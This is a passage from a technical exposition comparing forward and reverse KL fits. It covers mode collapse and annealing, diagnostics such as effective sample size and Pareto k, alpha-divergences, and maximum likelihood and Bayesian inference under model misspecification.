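With no growth in the difference, the formula gives 99%. A time of 25 is 500 gradient steps here. Starting too cool leaves too little time at temperatures above R². Starting too hot also worsens the result, because the means separate slowly at extreme temperatures and the later cooling has to be faster. The formula agreed well with simulations from 100 random starts per setting, though less well for starting temperatures close to R². Since R is usually unknown, the practical advice is to raise the starting temperature and the annealing time together, so that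 the cooling rate, log(starting temperature)/t₀, does not increase.

The model in the main experiment has weights fixed at one half, so it cannot match the 80/20 target. For well-separated modes, its reverse KL is ½ log(0.5/0.8) + ½ log(0.5/0.2), or 0.223 nats, if it covers both modes, and −log 0.8, also 0.223 nats, if it collapses onto the larger one. Success and failure therefore have practically the same reverse KL, and annealing only changes which of the two solutions training reaches. A further experiment with learnable weights is better evidence, since covering both modes can then bring the reverse KL to zero. This experiment showed the same trade-off between starting temperature and annealing time, and many of the failures with short annealing times and high starting temperatures came from vanishing weights.

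The trade-off also appeared with RealNVP flows in 128 dimensions, over 200 runs per setting, and with a five-mode target in which one mode had half the probability. For the two-mode target, a flow passed if its samples were spread widely enough along the line between the modes. A flow that gave the smaller mode 5% of the probability instead of 20% would pass, so these runs show that annealing can keep a mode but not that it gets the mode's weight right.

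All these targets have modes of equal width, which is a favourable case. In d dimensions, flattening multiplies the relative weight of a well-separated Gaussian mode with standard deviation s by s^(d(1−β)). With 100 dimensions and β = 0.5, a mode only 10% wider than another has its relative weight multiplied by 117. The narrower mode may then have almost no weight until late in the cooling, by which time the model's components have already settled elsewhere.

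If the locations of the modes are known, a more direct remedy is to run short Markov chains from each mode and add a maximum-likelihood term for their samples to the reverse KL objective, as *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) describes. This term heavily penalises the model for giving any of those samples a very low probability, but it cannot reveal unknown modes.

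## Comparing the two fits and testing them

For small targets we can compute both projections and see which errors each one accepts.

### One Gaussian for two humps

Let N(m, v) stand for the Gaussian with mean m and variance v. The target is an equal mixture of N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1), and the model family is all Gaussians. The forward projection matches the target's mean and variance, so it is N(0, 10). It peaks at zero, between the target's two peaks, where its density is about 28 times the target's. It puts 25% of its probability between −1 and 1, compared with 2.3% for the target.

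The reverse projection lies very close to one of the humps, N(−3, 1) or N(3, 1). Its divergence is just under ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the value at which the omission bound allows a model to miss half of the target. Each fit does badly by the other's criterion:

| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N(0, 10) | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| N(3, 1) | 8.31 | 0.69 |

"Mode-covering" and "mode-seeking" describe these fits only loosely. The forward fit covers the humps with its sides, while its own mode is in the gap. The reverse fit settles on one hump only because the humps are so far apart:

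| Humps at | Forward fit | Reverse fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ±1 | N(0, 2) | N(0, 1.94) |
| ±2 | N(0, 5) | N(0, 4.2) |
| ±3 | N(0, 10) | about N(−3, 1) or N(3, 1) |

With humps at ±1, the target is log-concave and has a single, rather flat peak. Reverse KL then has only one minimum, which must be at the centre by symmetry. At ±2 the target has two clear peaks, and the density halfway between them is about a quarter of the peak density, but the best reverse fit still covers both. It switches to covering only one when the humps are at about ±2.8.

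Even with the humps at ±3, the broad Gaussian N(0, 7.5) is a local minimum of reverse KL, at 0.84 nats. An optimiser that starts from a broad model centred between the humps can therefore stop at this minimum without reaching either hump.

If the hump at −3 has weight 0.7 and the one at 3 has weight 0.3, the forward fit moves to N(−1.2, 8.56). Reverse KL no longer has a broad local minimum, only one minimum near each hump. Its values there are close to −ln 0.7 = 0.36 and −ln 0.3 = 1.20, so the reverse fit is the one near −3.

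The heavier component does not always have the taller peak. Suppose two components are far apart, one with weight 0.7 and standard deviation 2, the other with weight 0.3 and standard deviation 0.5. The lighter component's peak is 1.7 times as high, but the reverse KL divergence is still 0.36 for a fit to the heavier component and 1.20 for a fit to the lighter one. Minimizing reverse KL therefore selects the component with the most probability, if the family can match each component equally well.

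When the model family can't match every component, reverse KL balances a component's weight against how well a model can fit it, as Zhang, Cheng and colleagues note in *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on faster video generation. Suppose every model must have variance 1. Fitting a component with weight 0.6 and variance 16 gives a reverse KL of 1.43 nats, of which 0.51 comes from the weight and 0.92 from the poor fit. Fitting a component with weight 0.4 and variance 1 gives only 0.92 nats, all from the weight, so reverse KL favors the lighter component.

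More flexible families may keep several modes and lose others. In *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, Xu (2026) trained normalizing flows by reverse KL on a target with eight components, and some of the flows covered only two of them.

### Independent Gaussians for a correlated pair

The two directions also differ when the target has only one mode. For example, when two independent Gaussians are fitted to a Gaussian pair with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the forward fit keeps both variances at 1. The reverse fit gives each variable a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which is its variance in the target once the other variable is known. Each fit has a divergence of 0.83 nats by its own criterion, so comparing these values gives no reason to prefer either direction.

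The two minimums are generally not equal for more than two variables. For three variables with pairwise correlations of 0.9, the minimum is 1.79 nats for forward KL and 1.08 nats for reverse KL.

Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, prove that no factorised model can get all the usual measures of uncertainty right. They consider three:

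- the variance of each variable;
- the precision of each variable, which is the corresponding diagonal entry of the inverse covariance matrix;
- the determinant of the covariance matrix, which determines the entropy when the distribution is Gaussian.

If the target's variables are correlated, a factorised model can match their variances or their precisions, but not both. For a Gaussian, the reciprocal of a variable's precision is the variance that remains once all the other variables are known. In a factorised model, knowing the other variables doesn't reduce the variance, so the remaining variance equals the full variance. In the target, it is smaller than the full variance for at least one variable.

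By Hadamard's inequality, the determinant is strictly less than the product of the variances and strictly greater than the product of the remaining variances. For the pair, each model variance must be 1 to match the variances, 0.19 to match the precisions, and √0.19, or about 0.436, to match the entropy. The theorem uses only the covariance matrices, so it applies to non-Gaussian targets and to any method of choosing the model.

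Their second theorem puts the common objectives in order. It includes the α-divergences,

D_α = (1 − ∫ p(x)^α q(x)^(1−α) dx)/(α(1 − α))

which approach reverse KL as α goes to 0 and forward KL as α goes to 1. It also includes two score-based divergences, which average the squared difference between the gradients of log p and log q, under the model or under the target, after rescaling by a covariance matrix. When a factorised Gaussian approximates a correlated Gaussian, the fitted variances never fall, and at least one rises, with each step in this order:

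1. score-based divergence averaged over the model;
2. reverse KL;
3. α-divergences, from small α to large;
4. forward KL;
5. score-based divergence averaged over the target.

For the pair with correlation 0.9, the formulas give:

| Objective | Variance | Precision | Error in entropy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score-based, model average | 0.105 | 9.53 | −1.42 |
| Reverse KL | 0.19 | 5.26 | −0.83 |
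| α = ½ | 0.436 | 2.29 | 0 |
| Forward KL | 1 | 1 | +0.83 |
| Score-based, target average | 1.81 | 0.55 | +1.42 |
| True values | 1 | 5.26 | |

Reverse KL matches the target's precisions, while forward KL matches its variances. There is always some α between 0 and 1 that matches the entropy, but its value depends on the number of variables and their correlations, so we can't just use ½. With three or more variables, the score-based divergences can also fail by returning variances of zero or infinity. Chen and colleagues extend part of the ordering to other weighted versions of the gradient comparison, showing that these also underestimate variances more than reverse KL does.

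The trade-off between accurate variances and accurate entropy grows with the number of variables. For 100 variables with pairwise correlations of 0.9, the reverse fit gives each a variance of 0.10 instead of 1, but its total entropy is only 2.9 nats too low. The forward fit gets every variance right, but its entropy is 112 nats too high. Margossian and Saul prove that in such cases the reverse fit's entropy error per variable shrinks to zero as variables are added, although every variance stays too small by a constant factor. The forward fit is therefore better for reporting an interval for each variable, and the reverse fit is better for estimating the entropy, as a physicist might need to do.

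The ordering is only a guide for non-Gaussian targets. Margossian and colleagues tested five such targets, and the variances did not follow the ordering on three of them. The fitted entropies followed it on all five, though the researchers did not have the true entropies to compare them with.

Reverse KL can even overestimate variances. In *Yes, but Did It Work?*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018) fitted a factorised Gaussian to the posterior of a standard model of a treatment's effects in eight schools. The posterior is funnel-shaped because the schools' effects must be close together when the parameter for the spread between schools is close to zero. The reverse fit put little probability in the narrow end, overestimated the spread, and therefore overestimated the variance of all eight effects.

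### Several targets at once

The directions also differ in how they combine several targets into one model. Suppose two forecasters give the distributions (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2, 0.8) over three outcomes, and we want one distribution close to both, weighting them equally. Minimising the average forward KL gives their ordinary average, (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). Minimising the average reverse KL gives their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one, which is (0, 1, 0).

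For targets pᵢ with weights wᵢ that sum to one, this follows from two identities:

Σᵢ wᵢ KL(pᵢ‖q) = KL(p̄‖q) + constant

Σᵢ wᵢ KL(q‖pᵢ) = KL(q‖g) + constant

Here p̄ is the weighted average of the targets and g is their rescaled weighted geometric mean. Neither constant depends on q, so each problem is an ordinary projection of a single combined target.

In *And, Or, and the Two KL Projections*, Ortega (2024) calls the average of the targets an "or" and their geometric mean an "and". The average suits targets that represent alternatives, one of which is true, because it keeps every outcome that at least one target allows. The geometric mean suits constraints that must all hold, because it drops every outcome that any target rules out. Ortega prefers this account to the popular explanation based on modes and support, which he finds vague.

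The "and" can give surprising results. Here it puts all the probability on the middle outcome, which both forecasters thought unlikely, because that is the only outcome neither ruled out. If each forecaster moves 0.01 of probability from their favourite outcome to the one they had ruled out, the geometric mean changes to (0.235, 0.529, 0.235), while the average stays the same.

The reverse fit also depends on whether we combine the targets before or after computing the divergence. If we treat N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1) as separate targets, the average reverse KL is smallest at N(0, 1), between them, whereas the reverse projection of their mixture was one of the humps.

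### Why a collapsed model can look perfect

In practice we rarely know the best fit in advance and have to test the model that training returns. The usual test draws from the model and computes importance weights w = p/q. From n draws, the effective sample size (ESS), as a share of n, is

(Σ w)²/(n Σ w²)

It is 100% when all the weights are equal, as they are when the model matches the target. An unknown constant in p cancels.

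For the fit N(3, 1) to the humps at ±3, the weight of a draw x is ½(1 + exp(−6x)). About 99% of draws have a weight between 0.50 and 0.51, so the ESS from 1,000 draws is typically about 99%, even though the fit misses half of the target. The broad forward fit covers both humps but has an ESS of only 54%.

The true ESS of the one-hump fit is around 10⁻¹⁵, because draws that land in the other hump would have weights in the tens of millions or more. But only about one in a billion of the model's draws falls below −3, so the ESS estimated from a sample is far too high unless the sample is enormous.

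Feng, Lai and colleagues (2026) call this problem a "fake ESS" in *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation*. In Xu's tests with 16 dimensions and eight components, a model equal to one component had an ESS of 98% to 99.6% but missed 87% of the target. The flows that covered two components had an ESS of 91% to 97% and missed 78% to 87%.

ESS falls when a model reaches every mode but gives them the wrong probabilities. The target in the annealing experiments has well-separated modes with probabilities of 80% and 20%. A model that puts 50% on each has importance weights of 1.6 and 0.4 and an ESS of 74%. A model that has collapsed onto the larger mode has the same reverse KL but an ESS of almost 100%, so choosing between training runs by ESS would select the collapsed model.

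The average weight has the opposite weakness, since it can reveal missing modes but not wrong mode weights. If the target is known only as p̃ = pZ, the average of p̃/q under the model is Z times the target's probability of the outcomes that the model can produce. Xu points out that dividing this average by an independent estimate of Z shows how much of the target the model misses. For the one-hump fit, a realistic sample gives an average close to Z/2, correctly showing that half the target is missing. But a model that reaches every mode gives an average of Z however wrong its mode weights are. The method also fails if the independent estimate of Z misses the same modes as the model.

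### Checks that use samples from the target

A sample from the target immediately reveals the missing hump, because half of the sampled points fall where the model has almost no density. Three checks use such a sample.

The simplest measure is the held-out log-likelihood, the average of log q over target samples not used in training. Like the training loss, it ranks models by forward KL but doesn't show how large the divergence is.

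The evidence upper bound (EUBO) is the average of log p̃ − log q over the target. It equals log Z plus the forward KL, just as the ELBO equals log Z minus the reverse KL. Blessing, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond ELBOs*, recommend the EUBO for detecting missing modes, to which the ELBO is much less sensitive. *Learning Boltzmann Generators via Constrained Mass Transport* (2025) uses the gap between the two bounds as a measure of fit. The unknown log Z cancels, leaving the sum of the forward and reverse KL.

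The forward ESS is 1/E_p[p/q]. The ordinary, or reverse, ESS estimates the same quantity, but the forward ESS uses draws from the target and therefore includes the huge weights.

For the two humps, where Z is 1, the checks give:

| Check | One-hump fit N(3, 1) | Broad fit N(0, 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ESS from 1,000 model draws | about 99% | about 54% |
| ELBO | −0.69 | −0.94 |
| Held-out log-likelihood | −10.42 | −2.57 |
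| EUBO | 8.31 | 0.46 |
| Gap between EUBO and ELBO | 9.00 | 1.40 |
| ESS from 1,000 target draws | practically 0 | about 54% |

The first two rows favour the one-hump fit because they use only draws from the model.

People who need these checks often have no target samples, which is why they used reverse KL. A long Markov chain can supply some, but *Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) warns that collapse is hard to detect when the chain itself fails. If the chain never reaches a mode, the model can miss the same mode and still pass every check. Forward KL training has this problem too, since Feng and colleagues point out that a mode absent from the training sample contributes nothing to the loss. The guarantee that forward KL avoids zeros therefore applies only to the modes in the sample.

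In Bayesian problems, the parameters used to simulate data sets can serve as exact posterior draws. Yao and colleagues fit the model to each simulated data set and record the probability that the fit assigns to values below the true parameter. If the fits are correct, these probabilities will be spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many repetitions. A lopsided histogram of them indicates bias, and a U-shaped one indicates that the fitted variances are too small.

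This test averages over simulated data sets, so it can miss a bad fit to the real data. In a cancer-classification example, one coefficient passed the test for bias even though the fit to the real data strongly underestimated it.

### The Pareto k diagnostic

Yao and colleagues also propose a test that needs only draws from the model. It fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest importance weights w and reports its shape parameter k, which is larger for heavier tails. In theory, when k is positive, the average of w^a is finite for a below 1/k and infinite for a above it, so the weights have infinite variance when k exceeds 0.5. Yao and colleagues consider the approximation close enough to use when k is below 0.5 and unreliable when k is above 0.7. Between those values they consider it imperfect but still useful, and they recommend correcting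 its estimates with the weights.

The correlated pair shows that k detects a fit that is too narrow in some direction. Along the diagonal, where the two variables rise together, the target's variance is 1.9, while the reverse fit's variance is 0.19 in every direction. For Gaussians with the same mean, the theoretical k is 1 minus the smallest ratio of model variance to target variance over all directions. This gives 0.90 for the reverse fit and 1 − 1/1.9, or 0.47, for the forward fit. The reverse fit therefore fails the diagnostic and the forward fit passes, although the reverse fit's reverse KL equals the forward fit's forward KL.

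The k diagnostic also detects unfinished training. In a linear regression with 100 predictors, Yao and colleagues got a k of 0.61 when they let the optimiser run until the ELBO had almost stopped changing, and 4.4 when they used the software's recommended stopping rule. For the eight-schools model, k was 1.00. Rewriting it in terms of standardised effects removed most of the funnel and lowered k to 0.64.

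Like ESS, k cannot detect a mode that the model never reaches. Yao and colleagues give the example of a target with 80% of its probability in one isolated mode and 20% in another. A Gaussian fitted to either mode has almost constant weights, so k is 0.

Because k measures the fit to all the parameters jointly, an approximation with a poor k can still predict well. In a comparison of methods for penalised regression, *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) found no clear relation between k and the error of the model's predictions relative to those from a long Markov chain.

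### Searching for missing modes

Finding a missing mode can be much cheaper than training a model that covers it. Xu's test starts an optimiser from many widely scattered points and records the distinct peaks of the target that it finds. It estimates the probability around each peak from the height and curvature there, as in the Laplace approximation. It then assigns draws from the model to the nearest peak and adds up the shortfalls:

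missing probability = Σⱼ max(pⱼ − qⱼ, 0)

where pⱼ and qⱼ are the shares of the target and the model at peak j. For the one-hump fit, the target's shares are ½ and ½ and the model's are 0 and 1, so the missing probability is ½. This test detects both lost modes and wrong weights. The estimates from height and curvature can be poor individually, but an error that multiplies every peak's probability by the same factor cancels.

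On artificial targets with known answers, the test estimated the missing probability to within 0.001, using 2.7% as much computation as training. To check whether the search had found every peak, Xu compared the peaks found from all the starting points with those found from a quarter of them. Of 60 test configurations, 16 passed both this check and a limit on peaks found by only one run, and the estimates for 15 of those 16 were accurate to within 0.01.

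The exception shows the main weakness. The search found only four of the eight modes with both numbers of starting points, so the result looked stable. With R starting points, a search is likely to miss any mode that a single run reaches with probability well below 1/R, even if that mode holds much of the target's probability. Xu also proves that no test based on finitely many evaluations of the target can rule out an unseen mode. Passing several tests makes a fit more credible, but only knowledge of the target itself, such as a proof that it is log-concave, can rule out missed modes.

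### Objectives between the two directions

The α-divergences are a compromise between the two KL divergences. For α strictly between 0 and 1, the integral in the definition lies between 0 and 1, so D_α is at most 1/(α(1 − α)), which is 4 at α = ½. Because they are always finite in this range, α-divergences can rank models even when a KL divergence is infinite for all of them. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) illustrates this with three language-model policies that all have an infinite reverse KL.

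That paper and *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) both reverse the meaning of α, putting forward KL at 0 and reverse KL at 1, so it is worth checking the endpoints before copying a value of α. The Rényi divergence, which takes the logarithm of the same integral, has the same minimiser for each α between 0 and 1. Matsumoto, Prada and colleagues (2026) note in *Surprisal-Rényi Free Energy* that its usual scaling gives forward KL at one end of this range but not reverse KL at the other, and they rescale it to give both.

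The fit can change abruptly as α varies. For the humps at ±3, the best Gaussian stays close to one hump until α reaches about 0.11, then jumps to a broad Gaussian over both. At α = ½ it is already about N(0, 9). An intermediate α is a compromise between the two criteria, but it can select almost the same fit as one of the two projections.

The α-divergences are also harder to minimise. Margossian and colleagues used 10,000 draws per step and still got stable results only on low-dimensional targets, because the gradient estimates become very noisy in high dimensions and as α approaches 1. Chen and colleagues note that the most practical methods use biased gradients. Values of α above 1 penalise missing regions even more strongly than forward KL, but they may make a whole family unusable. Yao and colleagues point out, for example, that at α = 2 the divergence from a Student-t target is infinite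 for every Gaussian.

A stronger penalty also does not help a method find modes that its samples never reach. Feng and colleagues tested a method that minimises the divergence with α = 2, and it missed modes on two targets. A loss that included samples from a separate search for modes recovered every mode on both targets.

Recent results in machine learning are mixed. Matsumoto and colleagues trained image classifiers on data sets in which some classes had very few examples. On a set with ten classes, their rescaled objective matched the accuracy of the standard loss, which is a form of forward KL. With 100 classes, the rescaled objective improved accuracy on the rarest classes at only one of three levels of imbalance.

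The evidence is better when the goal is varied output. *f-Trajectory Balance* reports that changing α during training led a molecule generator to produce more diverse high-scoring molecules. For language models, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments by Kruszewski and colleagues in which values of α closer to forward KL gave more diverse but less precise outputs.

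*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives a simple way to apply the idea to training text. It multiplies the usual loss for each token (a word or part of a word) by the model's own probability for that token, raised to the power 1 − α. At α = 1 this is maximum likelihood. With α = ½, a token with a model probability of 1% counts a tenth as much as one with a probability of 100%, so training concentrates on tokens that are already likely under the model. With α above 1, unlikely tokens count for more, which favours coverage.

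## What a learner converges to when every model is wrong

A learner that only receives data from the target usually converges to the forward projection, even if nobody chose that direction. Statisticians call the parameter of this projection the pseudo-true parameter, written θ* here. It is the true parameter only if the model family contains the target.

### Maximum likelihood

As observations accumulate, a model's average log-likelihood approaches E_p[log q_θ], which is highest where forward KL is lowest. Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) proves that the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ converges to θ* under regularity conditions, including that forward KL has a unique minimum at θ*.

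White also gives the size of the remaining error. With n independent observations, θ̂ is approximately Gaussian around θ* with covariance

A⁻¹BA⁻¹/n

where A is the average under p of the second derivatives of log q_θ(x), and B is the covariance matrix under p of its first derivatives, both at θ*.

*The Sandwich Estimator* (Geyer, 2003) derives the formula as follows. With one parameter, the slope of the total log-likelihood at θ̂ is zero, and it is approximately equal to the slope at θ* plus (θ̂ − θ*) times the second derivative at θ*. So θ̂ − θ* is approximately minus the slope at θ* divided by the second derivative. The slope at θ* is a sum of n independent terms with mean zero and variance B, so its variance is nB, while the second derivative is close to nA. The variance of θ̂ is therefore approximately B/(nA²). The estimator is called a "sandwich" because B sits between two copies of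 A⁻¹.

If the family contains the target, B equals −A and the formula reduces to −A⁻¹/n, the variance that statistical software usually reports. A gap between estimates of B and −A is therefore evidence that the model is wrong. Shalizi, in *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards*, a review of a later book by White, points out that the estimate often remains approximately Gaussian under quite severe misspecification, but generally with a different variance.

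For example, suppose a clinic counts its patients each day and fits a Poisson distribution, whose variance always equals its mean. The true counts follow a negative binomial distribution with mean 5 and variance 10, the same distribution as the number of tails before the fifth head of a fair coin. The Poisson log-probability of x patients is x log λ − λ − log x!. Its slope in λ is x/λ − 1 and its second derivative is −x/λ². The slope averages zero at λ* = 5, where A = −5/25 = −0.2 and B = 10/25 = 0.4. The variance of the estimate is therefore (0.4/0.04)/n = 10/n. This is correct because the estimate is the sample mean, and the variance of a mean of n counts is 10/n.

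The usual formula gives a variance of 5/n instead. A nominal 95% interval extends 1.96 × √(5/n) on each side of the estimate, which is only 1.39 times the estimate's actual standard deviation, so it covers λ* about 83% of the time. Collecting more data doesn't improve the coverage, because the interval and the error shrink at the same rate.

The remedy is to estimate A and B separately from the data. For the Poisson model, this replaces the sample mean with the sample variance in the standard error. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) derive the same correction for an exponential distribution with rate λ. The estimate of λ is 1/x̄, where x̄ is the sample mean, and its corrected standard error is s/(x̄²√n), where s is the sample standard deviation. When s equals x̄, as it should for exponential data, this is the usual standard error.

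The corrected interval measures only the uncertainty about λ* and does not improve the model's predictions. The fitted Poisson gives a 0.7% chance of a day with no patients, when the true chance is 3.1%. For a day with 15 or more patients, it gives 0.02% instead of 1.0%.

### Bayesian updating

A Bayesian learner has a probability distribution over the parameters and updates it with each observation. The log of the posterior odds of θ₁ against θ₂ is the log of the prior odds plus the sum of log(q_θ₁(xᵢ)/q_θ₂(xᵢ)) over the data. On average, each observation adds

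KL(p‖q_θ₂) − KL(p‖q_θ₁)

so the odds tend to grow exponentially in favour of the parameter with the lower forward KL. An advantage of 0.01 nats per observation typically gives odds of about 22,000 to one after 1,000 observations.

Robert Berk proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) that, under regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates on the set of parameters that minimise forward KL. In *The Bernstein-von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (2012), Kleijn and van der Vaart derived the posterior's limiting shape when the minimiser is unique. Bochkina reviews their result in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022). The posterior is approximately Gaussian with covariance −A⁻¹/n, and the error in its centre has covariance A⁻¹BA⁻¹/n.

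The width of the posterior therefore need not match the actual error. For the clinic, the posterior variance is close to 5/n, so a 95% Bayesian interval also covers λ* about 83% of the time. If the counts had a variance of 2.5 instead of 10, the interval would be too wide and cover λ* 99.4% of the time.

One correction is to raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before applying Bayes' rule. This divides the posterior variance by η, so η = 0.5 gives the clinic the correct 10/n. With several parameters, a single η generally cannot correct the width in every direction. Bochkina describes several compromises, such as matching the largest eigenvalue of the posterior's precision matrix to that of the sandwich formula.

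These results usually assume a smooth likelihood. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) replaces most of the smoothness conditions with the assumption that the log-likelihood and the log prior density are concave in the parameters. Misspecification here means only that a true parameter exists but the prior rules it out. The pseudo-true parameter is then on the boundary of the permitted region.

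For example, suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the prior is uniform between 10% and 50%. The posterior concentrates just below 50%. The log-likelihood has a slope of about 0.4n at that boundary, so the posterior decays exponentially away from it, with an average distance from the boundary of about 2.5/n. After 1,000 flips, this distance is 0.25 percentage points. A prior that allowed 60% would give a posterior standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so the learner with the wrong prior is much more certain. With several parameters, Brunel shows that the posterior can shrink at this faster 1/n rate in some directions and at the usual 1/√n rate along the boundary.

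### A tie between two wrong models

Berk's theorem does not determine what happens within the set of minimisers when there is more than one. Suppose a coin is fair, but a learner considers only two possibilities, a 1/3 or a 2/3 probability of heads, and starts with equal odds. Both candidates have a forward KL of 0.059 nats, so neither is better.

Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each tail halves them, so the posterior odds are

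2^(heads − tails)

After 10,000 flips, the difference between heads and tails has a standard deviation of 100 and an average size of about 80. The odds therefore typically favor one of two equally bad candidates by about 2⁸⁰, or 10²⁴, to one. There is a 93% chance that they exceed 1,000 to one.

The favourite keeps changing, because the difference is a random walk that returns to zero infinitely often. The waits between returns can be very long, but the favourite after 20,000 flips still has a one in four chance of differing from the favourite after 10,000. A learner that allowed every probability from 1/3 to 2/3 would converge to one half.

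Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, use a similar pair, 0.2 and 0.8, to show that misspecification can also slow learning when one candidate is better. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, both candidates are wrong but 0.8 is closer, and 50 flips fail to favour it about 10% of the time. If the coin lands heads 80% of the time, 0.8 is correct, and 50 flips fail to favour it about twice in a million.

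### Why variational Bayes reaches the same limit

Variational Bayes uses variational inference to approximate the exact posterior, minimising a reverse KL between distributions over parameters. The forward KL that defines θ* instead compares distributions over data. Using reverse KL to approximate the posterior therefore does not imply convergence to a reverse projection of the data distribution.

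Wang and Blei (2019), in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, prove that variational Bayes converges to the same θ* as the exact posterior. Their argument has three steps:

1. The exact posterior concentrates at the single point θ*.
2. A distribution with all its probability at one point treats the parameters as independent, since none of them varies. The factorised family can therefore approximate it as closely as required.
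3. The member of the family closest to the exact posterior must then also concentrate at θ*.

However much data there are, the approximation still affects the posterior's width. As in the earlier fit to a correlated pair, the limiting variational posterior matches the exact posterior's precisions but makes the variances of correlated parameters too small. Wang and Blei add that its intervals can nevertheless cover θ* often enough, because misspecification can make the exact posterior too wide.

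The difference in width eventually stops mattering for prediction because both posteriors shrink to θ*, but the gap between q_θ* and the true distribution remains. Wang and Blei conclude that someone who wants better predictions from a large data set should look for a better model rather than a more exact posterior.

Their simulations compared variational Bayes with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that samples from the exact posterior. In the first simulation, they fitted a Poisson model with group effects to overdispersed counts from ten groups of individuals. As the groups grew, the two methods came similarly close to θ* and predicted new data about equally well. In the second, they fitted a ten-topic model to documents generated from a 15-topic model. With at least 200 documents, the two methods again gave similar results.

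The theorem requires the global maximum of the ELBO, but the simulations could only confirm that the optimiser had reached a local maximum. The meaning of θ* also changes when a model has unobserved variables whose number grows with the data, such as each document's mixture of topics. Variational Bayes then replaces the likelihood with a lower bound and converges to the value that minimises a forward KL based on that bound. If the bound is tighter for some parameters than others, this θ* can differ from the pseudo-true parameter of the original model.

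### When the posterior misses the best member

The convergence theorems for Bayesian learners need stronger conditions when the model is wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen built a simple regression problem in which the posterior behaves badly for a long time. The learner predicts a number y by averaging over linear models that use the first p inputs, for p from 0 to 50, with a prior that favours small p. Every model assumes the noise variance is the same at all input values.

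Half of the data points have every input and y equal to exactly zero. In the other half, the inputs are independent standard Gaussians and y is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise with variance 1/20. The best member by forward KL has the correct four coefficients and a noise variance of 1/40, the average of 0 and 1/20. The points at zero lie exactly on the correct regression line.

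The posterior favoured models with far too many inputs. Over 30 runs, its average squared prediction error was about three times that of the best model in the family until about 100 observations. It eventually recovered, but raising the maximum number of inputs to 100 delayed the recovery. When the noise really was the same everywhere, standard Bayes performed very well, and the extra inputs did no harm.

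The explanation is that a Bayesian learner predicts with an average of many models, weighted by the posterior. The complex models make similar predictions at zero but disagree elsewhere, so their average has a small variance at zero and a larger one at other inputs. This resembles the true noise pattern, which no single member can represent. An average that halves the best member's predicted standard deviation at zero gains ln 2, or 0.69 nats, over that member on every data point there.

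A mixture of models can have a lower forward KL than the best single model, even when each of its components is a poor approximation. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) call this "hypercompression" in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. It can't happen when the set of models is convex, because the mixture would then be a member of the set. In linear regression, the set of coefficients is convex but the set of distributions is not, since the average of two Gaussians can have two peaks.

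This also explains how a good log score can come with bad predictions of y. For a single regression model with noise variance σ², the average log loss is the average squared error divided by 2σ², plus ½ log(2πσ²), so when σ² is fixed, a lower log loss means a lower squared error. The formula doesn't apply to mixtures, which can improve their log loss by getting the variance right while their average prediction gets worse.

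#### The SafeBayes remedy

SafeBayes, which Grünwald proposed in 2012, raises the likelihood to a power η and chooses η from the data. For each η on a grid, it goes through the observations in order. At each one, it averages the individual models' log losses, weighting each model by its posterior probability given the earlier observations. It then chooses the η with the smallest sum of these averages.

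A mixture can have a lower log loss than its models have on average, and scoring the models separately removes this advantage. For example, a mixture with half its weight on the 1/3 coin and half on the 2/3 coin predicts a fair coin, so its log loss is 0.693 nats on every flip. The average loss of the two separate coins is 0.752 nats. In the experiments, choosing η by the mixture's loss, as a standard Bayesian method would, failed because the posteriors causing the problem had low mixture loss.

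A small enough η works in theory if

E_p[(q_θ(x)/q_θ*(x))^η] ≤ 1 for every θ

At η = 1, this is Li's inequality for the forward projection onto a convex set. If it holds for a smaller η, the adjusted posterior is the same as the ordinary posterior of a model that contains the true distribution, so the standard convergence theorems apply, though learning takes roughly 1/η times as much data.

For the two-coin learner, if the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the average is 0.6 × 2^(−η) + 0.4 × 2^η, which is 1.1 at η = 1 and at most 1 when η is 0.58 or less. The ordinary posterior converges here anyway, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. For a fair coin, the average exceeds 1 for every positive η. A smaller η makes the odds less extreme, but they still grow without limit.

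In the regression experiment with points at zero, SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations to reach a given error as it did with a correct model. This is about as good as one could expect when half the points carry almost no information. With a correct model, SafeBayes predicted only slightly worse than standard Bayes.

#### How general is the failure?

Grünwald and van Ommen call their example "evilly chosen" and do not prove that the posterior would fail forever with infinitely many inputs. However, Grünwald and John Langford had proved such a failure for a more artificial classification problem. In Grünwald and van Ommen's example, the effect was smaller but still present when the points at zero had a little variance. Several non-Bayesian methods, including cross-validation with the log score, also had trouble with the same data, but choosing η by cross-validation with squared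 error worked well.

Bochkina attributes the failure partly to the prior, arguing that it pulls the posterior too far from the best parameter at this sample size. But her calculation sets a prior parameter to 40 when the experiment used 1/40, and it replaces the points at zero with ordinary noisy points, so it doesn't explain the original result. Grünwald and van Ommen tried other priors, and most did not help. One common alternative worked well until they increased the share of points at zero.

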